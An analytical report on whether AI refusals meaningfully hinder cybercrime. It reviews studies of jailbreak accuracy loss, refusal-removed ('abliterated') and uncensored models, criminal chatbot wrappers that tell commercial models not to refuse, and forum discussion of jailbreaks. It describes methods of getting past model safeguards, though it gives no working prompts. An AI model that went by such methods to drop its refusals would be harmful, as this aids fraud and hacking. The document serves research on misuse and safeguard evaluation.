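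The *jailbreak tax* is (*A* − *J*)/*A*, where *A* is the original model's accuracy and *J* is its accuracy after a jailbreak, counting only the questions it answers. If accuracy falls from 90% to 45%, the tax is 50%. The measured tax ranged from almost nothing to 92%, and jailbreaks that got answers equally often could differ greatly in how many of those answers were right. A test that counts only compliance may therefore exaggerate how much a jailbroken model helps.

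More capable models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's models, using five sets of multiple-choice biology questions. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, allowed to reason at length, lost 7.7% on average, and lost 2% under the attack that Zhu and colleagues consider the strongest. They tried ten ways of asking for each answer and kept the best score, so a user who tried fewer would probably see a larger loss.

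Weaker models lose more performance when jailbroken, but many of the jailbreaks came from people attacking safeguards against biological weapons, and more elaborate attacks tended to reduce performance more. Getting help with a phishing email usually takes a much less elaborate approach. Across all the models, performance fell by 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and by 12.0% on those that mainly needed recall. In a preliminary test of an agent, a selection of the jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40%. If the pattern extends to crime, a jailbreak should weaken a model less at writing a short phishing message than at helping with a long debugging session, though no one has tested either in this way.

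The jailbreak tax affects how much a reduced-refusal model adds. In the malicious code example, if a jailbreak always gets an answer but causes Haiku's average loss, a model that would have succeeded 50% of the time succeeds 33% of the time, which is worse than the 40% baseline. The criminal would ignore the jailbroken model, so the reduced-refusal version keeps its full gain of 0.09. With Opus's loss, the jailbroken model succeeds 46% of the time, and the gain shrinks to about 0.035. The example is invented and the losses were measured on biology tests, but it shows why bypassing refusals and removing them may not be equally useful to a criminal.

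### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to find out how dangerous an attacker could make it (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They produced one version of gpt-oss-120b that almost never refused and another trained to be as good as possible at hacking challenges, then compared both with the original and with o3.

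Neither change helped much with hacking. The version trained for hacking scored slightly higher than the original on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error. Every version scored below o3. None of the models succeeded on simulated networks without hints. The researchers estimated that reaching a 75% success rate on the professional challenges would take 367 tries at each, so repeated attempts would help only a very patient attacker.

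Removing refusals made no difference on the hacking tests because the original gpt-oss never refused any of them, and o3 refused only 0.7% of the time. The model failed for other reasons, such as managing its time badly, struggling with tools and abandoning promising approaches. On a biology test, by contrast, the original refused every question and scored zero, while the version altered to maximise its biological ability outscored human experts. It improved partly because it no longer refused and partly because of the extra training.

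OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety advisers judged even the adversarially trained versions to be below "High" capability, the company's term for abilities that would significantly increase existing risks of severe harm. This was one reason for releasing the model. OpenAI had an interest in that result, but the scale of its attempt makes the test demanding by the standards of ordinary criminals, who could not spend millions on training. However, the test used capture-the-flag challenges, which are the wrong tasks for most of these criminals. The challenges have no victim and involve no fraud, so a model's willingness to attempt them is weak evidence of how it would respond to a request for a fake bank notice.

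The finding about ability was soon outdated. By July 2026 Kimi K3, an open-weight model, could complete an average of 17 of the 32 steps on AISI's simulated company network, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, according to UK AISI and CAISI. The most capable American models averaged 28.5 steps. The finding about refusals has held up better, since Kimi K3's safeguards didn't prevent it from attempting the attack. But the two institutes did not repeat OpenAI's test of an altered model. CAISI says its GLM-5.2 results are a lower bound on how easily people could misuse that model, because it tested no versions with their refusals removed.

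### The same model with and without refusals

Removing a model's refusals might also damage it, leaving criminals with a more compliant model that does worse work. The damage to general knowledge seems to be small. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) compared six open-weight models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, before and after their refusals were removed. On 1,000 multiple-choice questions, five models' scores changed by less than one percentage point, four of them upward, and the sixth model's score fell by 2.1 points. Each answer was a single letter, so the test could have missed damage that appears only in longer work.

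Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026), in *Abliterated, but Better?*, tested models on longer work, running them as agents on two sets of hacking tasks. They compared each of two below-frontier models, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (which Yu and colleagues gave to penetration testers), with an altered version that someone else had published.

| Model | Exploiting known web flaws (78 tasks) | Triggering known software flaws (120 tasks) |
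|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Altered version solved 3 fewer | Altered version solved 2 more |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Both solved the same number | Altered version solved 14 more (36 against 22) |

Only the 14-task gain was statistically significant. It is large, but there are good reasons to doubt that removing refusals caused it. Zabihi and Pelaseyed found no refusals in excerpts from 650 runs of the unaltered models. They don't conclude that there were none, because the excerpts left out some of the text and they hadn't checked how reliably their method would detect a refusal. Still, if the unaltered model seldom refused, then by the formula removing refusals could add almost nothing, and the 14-task gain must have another explanation.

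The ranking may be due to chance, because each model attempted each task only once. It also reversed in a separate set of results on the same 120 tasks, from commercial providers running their own versions of GLM under different conditions. The altered models may also differ from the originals in more than how often they refuse. The label "abliterated", used for one kind of reduced-refusal model, is the publishers' own description of what they did. Zabihi and Pelaseyed summarise an earlier study of security agents by David and Gervais, in which some families of models improved a lot when altered and others got worse.

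Side effects could account for some of this. Fafuła (2026), in *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel*, gave original and altered models a series of harmless economic decisions. The originals made all 10,800 of their decisions without refusing, yet the altered models decided differently. The altered version of Google's Gemma expressed less confidence than the original, while the altered version of Alibaba's Qwen expressed more. A change in confidence might affect how long an agent persists with a hard task, and so how often it succeeds, even when refusals play no part. An "uncensored" model may therefore be better or worse for a criminal than the original at work the original would have done anyway.

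### The missing trial

No study has measured what real criminals produce with and without refusals, and no published trial has made the comparison with volunteers doing everyday work. The closest experiments compare original models with versions that refuse less, but on hacking tasks that the originals seldom refused, so the tasks with the highest refusal rates remain largely untested. Complaints on criminal forums about safeguards show that refusals frustrate some people, but not how much work refusals keep them from finishing.

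A trial with volunteers is feasible. Researchers could randomly assign people to one of two versions of the same model that differ, as far as possible, only in their refusals, and let everyone use search engines, translation software and a free chatbot. The tasks would have to include both ordinary work, such as translating a conversation or repairing a script, and requests that reveal a harmful purpose. Measuring how many tasks people finish, and how long they take, would show whether refusals stop them or only delay them. Guidance on such trials may improve, since NIST, the US standards agency, is taking comments until February 2027 on draft practices for evaluating uplift.

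Real offenders are harder to study. When an AI company tightens a model's refusals, as Google did with Gemini after the Reuters test, it might learn something by comparing what suspected fraudsters got from the model before and after. But it couldn't tell those who gave up from those who switched to another company's chatbot or downloaded a model of their own, because both groups would disappear from its records.

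## Studies of the market in unrestricted models and criminal chatbots

Criminals' purchases are indirect evidence of how much refusals hinder them. If refusals blocked a lot of profitable work, criminals should pay well for a model that never refuses, and sellers should be able to stay in business selling one. Such products went on sale within five months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Researchers who bought some of them mostly found familiar commercial models under new names, and a few sellers took the money and supplied nothing.

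### What sellers offer

Hardly any sellers seem to train their own models, according to Rapid7. Many offer a *wrapper*, a website or chat bot that passes the customer's messages to a commercial model along with instructions meant to stop it from refusing. Others run an open-weight model on a server and charge for access, so the customer doesn't have to set it up. Criminals also trade stolen accounts with ordinary AI companies and stolen API keys, which are codes that let a program use a model at the key owner's expense. Some phishing services now include a model.

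| Product | Refusals the buyer meets | Who could cut it off |
|---|---|---|
| Wrapper around a commercial model | Fewer, while the seller's workaround lasts | The model's developer |
| Hosted open-weight model | Few, if the seller chose a reduced-refusal version | The company that rents out the server |
| Stolen account or key | The usual number | The developer or the account's owner |
| AI features in a phishing service | Depends on the model and the task | The model's host, or police who seize the service |

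When a criminal uses a stolen account, the bill and the usage records are in the owner's name, but the model refuses as often as it would for anyone else. Rapid7 reports that free tools and stolen access are often the default at the cheap end of the market. That would make sense if many buyers mainly want an ordinary model without paying for it and can tolerate its refusals. A company's stolen account may also hold uploaded contracts, source code or customer data, which a thief could sell or use for extortion.

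### The 212 services of 2023

*Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024) was the first systematic study of this market. The researchers collected 13,353 listings posted on nine underground marketplaces and forums between November 2022 and October 2023. Only 25 of these advertised a criminal chatbot. The 25 listings covered 14 products, and a single seller had posted 11 of them.

The other 198 of the study's 212 "services" were free chatbots on Poe and FlowGPT, two public sites where anyone can make a chatbot by adding instructions to an existing model. The researchers used software to pick out chatbots with suspicious descriptions, then asked each for malicious code, phishing emails and scam pages. They counted a chatbot as malicious if at least one of its three answers to a request was usable. An unmodified model might sometimes have passed that test too, so the 14 products are better evidence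 of a criminal trade than the full 212.

The researchers traced the whole collection to eight underlying models. Four came from OpenAI (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the older Davinci-002 and Davinci-003), two came from Anthropic (Claude Instant and Claude 2), and two were altered versions of Meta's open-weight Llama. For some of the advertised products, the researchers found the model's name in the program's code or network traffic. For three others, they used software that identifies a model from its answers and was right about 87% of the time in tests. Of the seven products whose model they identified, six ran on OpenAI models. GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, turned up only among the free chatbots, so the paid products already ran on models below the frontier.

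This dependence made the products fragile. Three stopped working when OpenAI retired the two Davinci models in January 2024, and two more disappeared when their websites closed. By March 2024 only four of the nine products that the researchers had obtained still worked, but 24 of the 25 advertisements were still up, so a count of advertisements would have shown almost no decline.

### What the products could do

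Lin and colleagues tested the nine products with 31 requests taken from the sellers' demonstrations, making each request three times. The sellers had presumably picked examples that worked well, so the test should have favoured the products. The results below are shares of all answers.

| Product | Advertised price | Code that compiled | Readable phishing emails | Web pages that worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
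| EscapeGPT | $64.98 a month | 67% | 50% | 100% |
| DarkGPT | $0.78 for 50 messages | 65% | 87% | 33% |
| Evil-GPT | $10 | 57% | 93% | 20% |
| WolfGPT | $150 | 52% | 100% | 13% |
| CodeGPT | 10 forum tokens | 29% | 27% | 13% |
| BadGPT | $120 a month | 22% | 13% | 13% |
| FreedomGPT | $10 for 100 messages | 21% | 87% | 0% |
| MakerGPT | 10 forum tokens | 11% | 0% | 13% |
| XXXGPT | $90 a month | 5% | 0% | 27% |

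The researchers found no clear link between price and quality. BadGPT cost $120 a month and did badly at everything, while Evil-GPT cost $10 and did fairly well at code and emails.

Some sellers advertised the ability to attack particular known flaws. For two of those flaws, the researchers set up a vulnerable system and ran the 22 programs that had compiled. None worked, and most only printed a description of the flaw or fetched a web page about it.

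The phishing emails were also unimpressive. Eighty-three Americans recruited online looked at genuine emails, phishing emails from these products, and phishing emails from before GPT-3.5. They recognised 78% of the products' emails as phishing, compared with 69% of the older ones. The figures for fake websites were 73% and 58%. Criminals had thought the older messages good enough to send, while the products' messages were unedited chatbot output. The participants also couldn't see sender addresses or links. Later models did so well against human experts in Heiding and colleagues' experiment that this result is now mainly of historical interest.

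### What a sale reveals

The study compares the products' prices, which went up to $199 a month, with the $399 price of a computer worm, and concludes that chatbots were a cheaper source of malicious code. But the worm was a finished program, whereas the chatbots' code compiled at most two-thirds of the time, and customers still had to get it to work.

The only direct evidence of income comes from WormGPT, the best-known product. Lin and colleagues found two of its cryptocurrency addresses and counted 84 payments, worth $28,325, between 20 July and 12 September 2023. The 27 payments in Bitcoin averaged about $990 and the 57 in Ethereum about $27. Neither average is close to the advertised price of €109 a month, so the number of subscribers can't be worked out from the total. The payments also aren't evidence that the product helped anyone commit a crime. The researchers paid for WormGPT themselves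 and never received access, and other buyers complained on forums of the same problem. The researchers couldn't get access to FraudGPT or BLACKHATGPT either.

Rapid7 dates the original WormGPT's closure to August 2023, though it was still receiving payments in September and its sales page was still up in June 2024. Several unrelated services now use the name. Rapid7 found that they share no code with the original and are often wrappers around mainstream models such as xAI's Grok or Mistral's Mixtral. It describes many smaller brands as short-lived or fraudulent, though some provide a model that rarely refuses requests.

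Advertisements show that someone offers a product and roughly what it costs. A test purchase can also show which model the product uses and what that model produces. Researchers would have to follow the buyers to find out whether they use it successfully. Even usage counts are ambiguous. The suspicious chatbots on FlowGPT averaged 10,603 uses each, compared with 3,846 for 100 popular ordinary ones, but the counter doesn't record whether people were writing scams or sexual jokes.

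Sales figures also exclude criminals who use a free chatbot or download a free model. Low sales could therefore mean that refusals rarely matter, or that people who want to avoid them can do so for free.

### Uncensored models for download

In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin and colleagues, some of whom also worked on *Malla*, tried to count the uncensored models available for free. They looked at Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, which hosted more than 700,000 by mid-2024. Testing them all was impractical, so the team collected 17,104 candidates, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored". They then mapped which models were derived from which others, since a descendant of an uncensored model is probably uncensored too. They classified the rest with software trained on about 1,200 known examples each of censored and uncensored models.

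The study labelled 11,598 models as uncensored. The team tested 84 of these and judged all the labels correct, though the label doesn't mean that a model never refuses. The uncensored models answered 69% of openly harmful requests, compared with 23% for 22 ordinary models. The gap was wider for fraud (79% against 25%) and malware (89% against 30%). These figures cover only requests that reveal a criminal purpose, so they don't show how often the models would answer requests that look like office work.

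About three-quarters of the 11,598 models are compressed copies, which leaves just under 3,000 distinct models. People make the copies so that a model will run on cheaper hardware. This makes the models easier to run at home but doesn't add a new ability.

The download figures are also easy to misread. The average of 15,461 downloads per model implies about 179 million in all, but the ten most popular models account for nearly half of those, and only about 8% of the models had more than 10,000. Mistral-7B, an ordinary model that its French developer released in 2023 without safeguards, has the most, with almost 20 million. Two other standard Mistral models are next, followed by older research models from EleutherAI, a non-profit group. Many developers use such models as a starting point for their own work, and one person or automated system can download a model many times.

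The team also searched the web and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for applications built on these models. Some of the web applications below offered more than one kind of service.

| Where | Applications found | Erotic role-play | Erotic or other adult stories | Hacking or malicious code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 52 | 37 | 8 | 10 |
| GitHub | 229 | 11 | 3 | 0 |

Most of the GitHub projects did harmless things such as processing documents or running a private chatbot. The study counts erotic role-play and storytelling as cybercriminal activities, which makes the market for fraud and hacking look much larger than it is. Sexual fiction about adults is lawful in many countries. Some of the role-play involved child sexual abuse, which is a serious concern but unrelated to phishing or scripts. Even the ten hacking applications may have lawful customers, because penetration testers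 also want a model that doesn't keep refusing their requests.

The evidence from criminal forums is more relevant but much scarcer. On three forums, the team found 32 listings that mentioned these models. Twenty promoted an application. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to set up a free alternative to products like WormGPT. These instructions must make it harder for sellers to charge much.

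### Which models criminals choose in 2026

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest January-February 2026* (2026) found that criminals were mostly still using commercial chatbots in early 2026, even though free uncensored models were plentiful. Check Point, like Rapid7, is a security vendor with an interest in how serious the threat appears, but this finding is modest. Forum users of all skill levels were looking into running their own models, but commercial models remained more productive, even for people with openly malicious aims.

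Criminals wanted to leave mainstream AI services to avoid refusals and account bans, and to keep their work private. A ban can do more damage than a refusal, because the criminal loses the account and any work saved in it and must start again under another identity. Some forum users found it hardly worth working out a new way around the safeguards when the company would eventually close the account. Others discussed which companies were less strict.

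Running a model privately avoids bans, but users complained about the cost and the results. Forum estimates ranged from $5,000 to $50,000 and from 3 to 12 months of training, and users admitted that the models still made things up. At $100 a month, about the price of several 2023 products, $5,000 would buy more than four years of access to someone else's model. One seller of hacking tools called a local model "more of a burden than something productive". The developers of RAPTOR, a legitimate security tool, also found that locally run models often wrote broken exploit code, while leading commercial models reliably wrote code that compiled, for about 3 cents per flaw.

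These complaints may not apply to simpler work. The forum estimates include training, which someone who downloads a finished model can skip. The small models in the Braunschweig trial wrote working lures cheaply, though some needed further training. The forum evidence is also from January and February 2026, and at least one user was trying models from 2023. Much better models have come out since, including Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. But Kimi K3 needs data-centre hardware, so a criminal would have to rent expensive machines or rely on a hosting company that could ban them.

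A few owners of private models have offered to use them to answer other people's forbidden requests. Check Point Research doubts that this will become a lasting business, because many earlier criminal chatbots did not work as promised.

### EvilTokens

Criminals can also get AI as part of a larger product. EvilTokens, a phishing service sold through the messaging app Telegram, breaks into Microsoft 365 accounts using *device-code phishing*, which abuses the codes people use to connect a television or printer to an account. The criminal requests a code from Microsoft and persuades the victim to enter it on Microsoft's real login page. This gives the criminal access even if the victim has a second login check. The security company Huntress saw the first attacks on 19 February 2026, and a wave that began on 2 March hit 344 organisations in 16 days.

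The service uses AI to write lures and to analyze mailboxes that criminals have broken into. Cisco Talos' *ARToken*, which draws on research by the security company Sekoia, reports that Llama models score each mailbox's financial potential and that GPT-4o mini translates emails. The service then proposes three frauds suited to that mailbox. *EvilTokens* (Devendorf, 2026) also describes email summaries written by Llama. In August, *What is EvilTokens?* (Morag, 2026) described a service that picks out the stolen data most useful for fraud.

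None of this requires a frontier or uncensored model. Carlini and colleagues ran GPT-4o mini, among other cheap models, on the Enron emails, and models rarely refuse to summarise or translate business correspondence. EvilTokens is therefore good evidence that criminals find cheap mainstream models useful enough to build into a product, but weak evidence of demand for models without refusals.

Huntress' *EvilTokens and the Rise of AI-Powered Phishing* reported a 1,380% rise in all device-code phishing that the company detected, from the second half of 2025 to the first four months of 2026. Two news reports misdescribed this figure. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'Organised crime operating like a tech startup'*, credited the group with a 1,380% rise in AI-enabled attacks, and IT Security Guru's *AI-Powered Phishing Attacks Surge 1,380% as Criminal Platforms Render MFA Obsolete* (2026) made a similar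 claim in its headline. Axios' *Phishing enters automation era* (2026) reported the figure correctly.

The figure means that Huntress detected 14.8 times as many attacks in the later period as in the earlier one. If Huntress compared totals, the monthly rate rose about 22-fold, because the later period was two months shorter. The figure can't be EvilTokens' growth rate, because Huntress first saw the service after the earlier period had ended, and it isn't a count of attacks that used AI. Other counts differ widely. IT Security Guru reports that Huntress and Microsoft together recorded a tenfold increase in attempts, while ThaiCERT's *Alert* (2026) cites a 37.5-fold increase in phishing pages found by the company Push Security.

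All three agree that device-code phishing spread fast, but it started from a low level. Microsoft detected about 8.3 billion phishing emails in the first quarter of 2026 and judged that device-code phishing was not yet as widespread as the main trends. The monthly total of phishing emails fell from 2.9 billion in January to 2.6 billion in March, when the large EvilTokens wave occurred.

It is harder to say how much of the spread is due to AI. Huntress emphasises that no two lures in that wave were identical, which Axios reports as a sign of generative AI. But a simple template that fills in names and adds random characters would also make every lure different. Cisco Talos recovered two lures from a closely related service that differed in little more than such details. The lures that Huntress saw were better suited to their readers' jobs, so a model probably did write many of them. The service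 may also have spread because it offered criminals a login trick that many victims had never seen, and because it ran on reputable cloud services that security software tended to trust.

Its prices also don't show whether customers value the AI highly or would have paid the same for the kit without it. IT Security Guru lists two email-sending tools at $600 and $1,000 and the kit for capturing accounts at $1,500, with no separate charge for AI.

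## Studies of what criminals say on underground forums

People on underground forums trade tools, ask for help and mock one another's code, so researchers can read what users tried to do with AI and how they think it went. Customers sometimes discuss whether a product works, which prices and advertisements can't show. In the largest such study, Hughes and colleagues found that AI had changed little in the technical side of cybercrime by the end of 2025. Criminals used it more for spam, fake accounts and low-paid frauds. In the first half of 2026 coding with AI became common on the forums, though it still mainly helped people who could already program.

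### From 100 million posts to 3,203 threads

The study draws on CrimeBB, a database at the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre with more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. The researchers searched it for 13 words and phrases, including "GPT", "AI", "model" and "prompt", and kept every thread with at least one matching post, 808,526 in total. They then dropped threads that began before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, which left 97,895 up to December 2025.

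The search was very loose. Almost 88% of the matching threads began before ChatGPT existed, presumably because words such as "model" and "prompt" have many other uses. Many of the remaining 97,895 threads must also have had little to do with language models.

There were too many threads to read closely, so the researchers used software to sort them into 122 topics. They judged 11 of these to be about AI, and none of the 11 drew more than 100 threads in any month. They then chose 3,203 threads to read: 300 taken at random, spread across forums and dates, another 300 spread across the topics, and 2,603 that gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model, picked out as being about *vibe coding*. Vibe coding means asking a model for code in plain language and paying little attention to how the result works. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

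Desmarais reports in *Cybercriminals gave AI a go — and came away disappointed, study finds* that the team analysed over 100 million posts. That figure is the size of the whole database.

### Why 1.9% isn't a rate of adoption

The model had to give each of the 97,895 threads a single label.

| Label | Threads | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Using AI coding tools | 1,821 | 1.9% |
| Discussing AI coding in general | 432 | 0.4% |
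| AI changed how the user works | 244 | 0.2% |
| AI helped the user past a barrier | 106 | 0.1% |
| Other | 95,292 | 97.3% |

The 1.9% and 97% are shares of the threads collected, and the loose search had brought in many unrelated ones. They don't show what share of cybercriminals code with AI or have no use for it. A stricter search would have raised the 1.9% without any change in what criminals do. The labels also covered only coding and hacking, so a thread about using ChatGPT to answer victims of a romance scam belonged under "other", along with threads that had nothing to do with AI.

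When Hughes and colleagues read the threads, they also found that the model had almost always chosen wrongly among the four specific labels. It was some help in deciding what to read, because roughly 80% of the threads it picked did concern AI or vibe coding. But the random and topic samples contained uses of AI that were missing from the model's selection and far more common than the ones in it, so the model had labelled a lot of AI use as "Other".

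Even if every conversation were labeled correctly, the totals would not show how many people use chatbots, because someone who uses one every day may never start a thread about it, while one enthusiast may start ten.

A narrower search has similar limits. Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues (2026), in *All the Pieces Matter!*, searched nine boards of the darknet forum Dread for 32 expressions, such as "ChatGPT" and "deepfake", and found them in 0.30% of 373,024 posts and comments. That total goes back to February 2018, nearly five years before ChatGPT, and mentions per month rose about twentyfold after its release. The hacking board accounted for 62% of the mentions, but only about 1% of its posts and comments contained one. Sundriyal and colleagues write that AI "saturates" boards of this kind, which seems too strong a word for that share.

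### Code for people who can already program

Forum users who could program said they used chatbots instead of searching for error messages, looking up syntax or copying solutions from programming websites. Much of their praise concerned legitimate jobs and hobbies. One user had spent an hour trying ten scripts found online, none of which listed the subject lines of emails on a server exactly as required. ChatGPT wrote one that worked the first time. This saved the user some time compared with using a search engine, on a task that a chatbot would have no reason to refuse.

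Forum users repeatedly said that people needed to know what to ask for and which part of the code had broken. Beginners lacked that knowledge and found AI coding tools less useful than ready-made scripts. When one user posted instructions for disguising malware with a model's help, another replied that the result would be easy work for a security analyst. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new vulnerability or make malware harder to detect.

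In the experiments, by contrast, beginners often gained most, but the control groups couldn't buy or borrow a finished criminal tool, as a beginner on a forum can.

The forum evidence also has weaknesses. Hughes and colleagues warn that people judge their own productivity badly, and that the most effective users of these tools may have little reason to post about them. Beginners whose scripts worked had less reason to ask for help than those whose scripts failed, so complaints may be overrepresented.

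Forum users were excited about criminal chatbots and often asked for free access, but they posted few accounts of anyone doing anything useful with them. After one chatbot was withdrawn, people who claimed to be its developers wrote that anyone could get the same or better results from a jailbroken ChatGPT. They said the chatbot ran on GPT-J 6B, a small open-weight model from 2021 that was already far behind the frontier. Discussion of these products has declined since early 2024.

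Sellers and journalists have also suggested that an unrestricted chatbot could train new hackers. Hughes and colleagues think this overstates how much newcomers want such training. Many join a forum for company and a reputation as much as for knowledge, and several users complained about AI-written posts because they had come to talk to people. If they are right, a chatbot that teaches hacking removes only one obstacle to becoming a cybercriminal, and perhaps not the main one.

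### Spam, search results and romance

AI made the most difference in schemes that already relied on automation and earned very little per attempt. In search manipulation, for instance, people build large numbers of websites, push them up Google's rankings and collect advertising money. From 2024 they complained that their income was falling because web users were turning to chatbots or reading the AI summaries at the top of Google's results. Many responded by having models write more pages to make up for the loss.

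The work still took a lot of human effort. Users edited the text by hand because search engines penalise low-quality pages. Small schemes such as selling AI-written e-books often made only a few hundred dollars a week. Some users were trying to get chatbots to recommend their sites or products. One claimed to own more than 30% of the sources that a chatbot cited on a specialist subject, but had gained no extra visitors from it.

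Criminals also commonly used AI to run fake social media accounts. Platforms catch these accounts partly by their repetitive behaviour, and AI can vary their text and activity. The University of Edinburgh's announcement of the study, *AI fails to make inroads with cybercriminals*, lists hiding such patterns among the most successful uses.

Forum users also used AI for romance fraud and for selling sexual chat under a false identity. Some wanted to hold more conversations at once. Others used generated pictures and cloned voices to make a few conversations more convincing, or tried to get fake accounts past identity checks.

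AI made conversation easier, but it did not make these schemes reliably profitable. Forum users thought that some potential victims now went to chatbots for romance, and that others had grown wary of anyone who might be a machine. One adviser told a seller to stress that customers would be talking to a real woman and to charge more for it. Anderson and colleagues place this saturation last among their six stages. Once everyone can easily produce fluent messages, fluency is no longer an advantage, and sellers have to compete on something else. One user bet that if 5,000 members copied a scheme built around an AI-generated influencer, 4,995 would fail. The number is a guess, but other users described the same crowding.

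The forums contained much less about fraud against companies. Users mostly discussed news stories about faked voices and video calls, and few described trying anything themselves. Hughes and colleagues suspect that more professional groups do this work elsewhere. Their study therefore provides little evidence about how useful AI is for business email compromise.

### Whether safeguards slowed people down

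In 2023 and early 2024, forum users often shared working jailbreaks. From late 2024 they grew increasingly frustrated because jailbreaks had become harder to find and usually stopped working within days. Many considered DeepSeek's models more permissive than American ones. Others moved to downloadable models, where a jailbreak keeps working because nobody updates the model, but they found these slower and much less capable.

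Hughes and colleagues regard this as compelling evidence that safeguards hinder beginners and make crime harder to run at scale. This is compatible with the Reuters test, in which all six chatbots wrote phishing emails after mild persuasion, because the reporters needed only a few emails. Someone who wants a chatbot to handle hundreds of conversations a day needs a method that works every time and doesn't get the account banned, so safeguards that a reporter can get past in minutes can keep causing problems for a criminal business.

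Part of their evidence comes from the market for fake nude pictures of real women. In 2023 sellers were charging about a dollar per picture, which suggests that customers couldn't easily make them with mainstream tools. Hughes and colleagues propose tracking such prices over time to measure how well safeguards work. Researchers could also track the price of working jailbreaks. A falling price would suggest that refusals were becoming easier to avoid, though it could also mean that fewer people wanted to avoid them.

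Forum posts also suggest that, at least up to 2025, beginners trying to write malware were limited more by their own lack of skill and the weakness of the models than by refusals. Criminal chatbots would discuss anything, but their users reported that they couldn't produce working code without expert guidance.

### The change from January 2026

Hughes and colleagues later extended their search to 10 July 2026, which brought the total to 175,290 threads. The new period had about four times as many matching threads per month as the old one, though changes in what the database collected could explain some of the increase. They read 575 of the threads closely.

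The main change was that many forum users started using Anthropic's Claude to code, at about the same time as the legitimate software industry did. They mostly used it for ordinary programming in support of illegal businesses. Beginners complained that they couldn't get anything useful from it, and many users now had AI-written projects they struggled to maintain. Jailbreaks became more elaborate, which the researchers attribute to AI companies' fairly successful efforts to stop them. Some users offered to remove the watermarks that mainstream models add to images, and others sold fake Claude subscriptions.

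Another round of AI labelling selected 548 of the 575 threads. Hughes and colleagues had warned that their first AI-selected sample would be wholly misleading if taken alone, because it overrepresented talk about coding. The 2026 sample may exaggerate the importance of coding in the same way. But their separate search for product names shows a rapid rise in threads mentioning Claude in early 2026, so the change is probably real. The university's headline, that AI "fails to make inroads", describes the earlier period better than 2026.

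Wider use of AI did not obviously raise incomes. People often announced that they had finished a program with AI and then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Freelance programmers reported falling prices and less work, and in one typical discussion users were supplementing their fraud income with low-paid manual jobs. The researchers describe AI coding as a new baseline rather than a gold rush. A tool that halves the time needed to write a program saves its first users a lot of effort, but once all their rivals have it, customers can expect to pay less.

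### Vibercrime and the Stand-Alone Complex

Hughes and colleagues describe two possible futures to judge how far AI might change cybercrime. In *Vibercrime*, the smaller change, criminals adopt AI piecemeal for coding and simple administration. Skilled programmers get somewhat more done, and beginners release fragile products that they don't understand. Groups may need fewer staff, but their businesses stay much the same. In the *Stand-Alone Complex*, named after a Japanese animated series, largely autonomous agents run whole operations. One person could then buy a "crime gang in a box" and do work that now takes many specialists.

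Vibercrime fits the evidence better, except that on the forums up to 2025 AI had not noticeably lowered the barrier for beginners. In the version accepted for a workshop in June 2026, Hughes and colleagues wrote that complaining about the rise of the "Vibercriminal" might overstate the disruption so far. The abstract of the extended version drops that remark and describes the existing trade in criminal services as intensifying. AI coding has since spread, as Vibercrime would require, but it still rewards people with skills.

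There are also small signs of the Stand-Alone Complex. People who run large numbers of fake accounts already use automation against the platforms' algorithms, and in 2026 some forum users began giving agents dull administrative and maintenance work. Hughes and colleagues found no sign of agents running an entire criminal business.

### Criminals who don't post

These findings may leave out successful criminals, who have little reason to explain their methods on a forum that anyone can join. CrimeBB covers open forums, so it could miss private groups and individuals who keep quiet.

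Dupont, Whelan and Paquette (2026) studied a more exclusive group in *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI*. They used the search tools of Flare Systems, a security company where Paquette works, to find 12,707 threads from January to July 2025, and kept 163 after excluding discussions of sexual imagery, dubious cryptocurrency schemes and bare lists of AI tools. The threads contain 2,264 messages by 1,661 people on 21 forums. Almost half come from XSS and Exploit, which admit members only by invitation or after vetting.

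These users held much the same views as those on the open forums. They talked most about misusing mainstream products, and ChatGPT came up in about half of the 61 threads that mentioned a legal AI tool. They named 27 criminal products, 21 of them only once or twice, and experienced members dismissed several as marketing. Many thought AI was more promising for fraud than for malware. Dupont and colleagues conclude that in the first half of 2025 criminals were still experimenting with AI out of curiosity.

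The vetted forums had more of a market. One seller on Exploit advertised software that would phone victims in several languages and talk to them like a person. Others offered to set up private models for customers who lacked the hardware or expertise. Members also discussed rehearsing a con with a chatbot, and using software to prompt call-centre staff during conversations or to negotiate with ransomware victims. Hughes and colleagues saw little practical discussion of such things on open forums. The advertisements suggest that services for organised fraud may appear first on forums that outsiders can't easily read, though an advertisement isn't evidence that the software works.

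Experienced members also warned that AI companies keep records of conversations and cooperate with the police, and that a criminal chatbot might be a trap or might take its customers' stolen data. These fears could deter criminals from using even a chatbot that never refuses a request.

Dupont and colleagues note that, even with vetting, members may keep their most valuable methods to themselves, and some of the people posting are probably security analysts pretending to be criminals. Their search could also have missed relevant threads, especially those full of slang.

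Hughes and colleagues answer the objection by pointing to the trade's history. When criminal tools were hard to use, people began selling help with setting them up, and sellers later began renting out the finished service. The researchers argue that if AI were bringing large gains, people would by now be selling guides, adapted tools and technical support on the forums, even if the most successful users kept quiet. They found very little of this up to the end of 2025.

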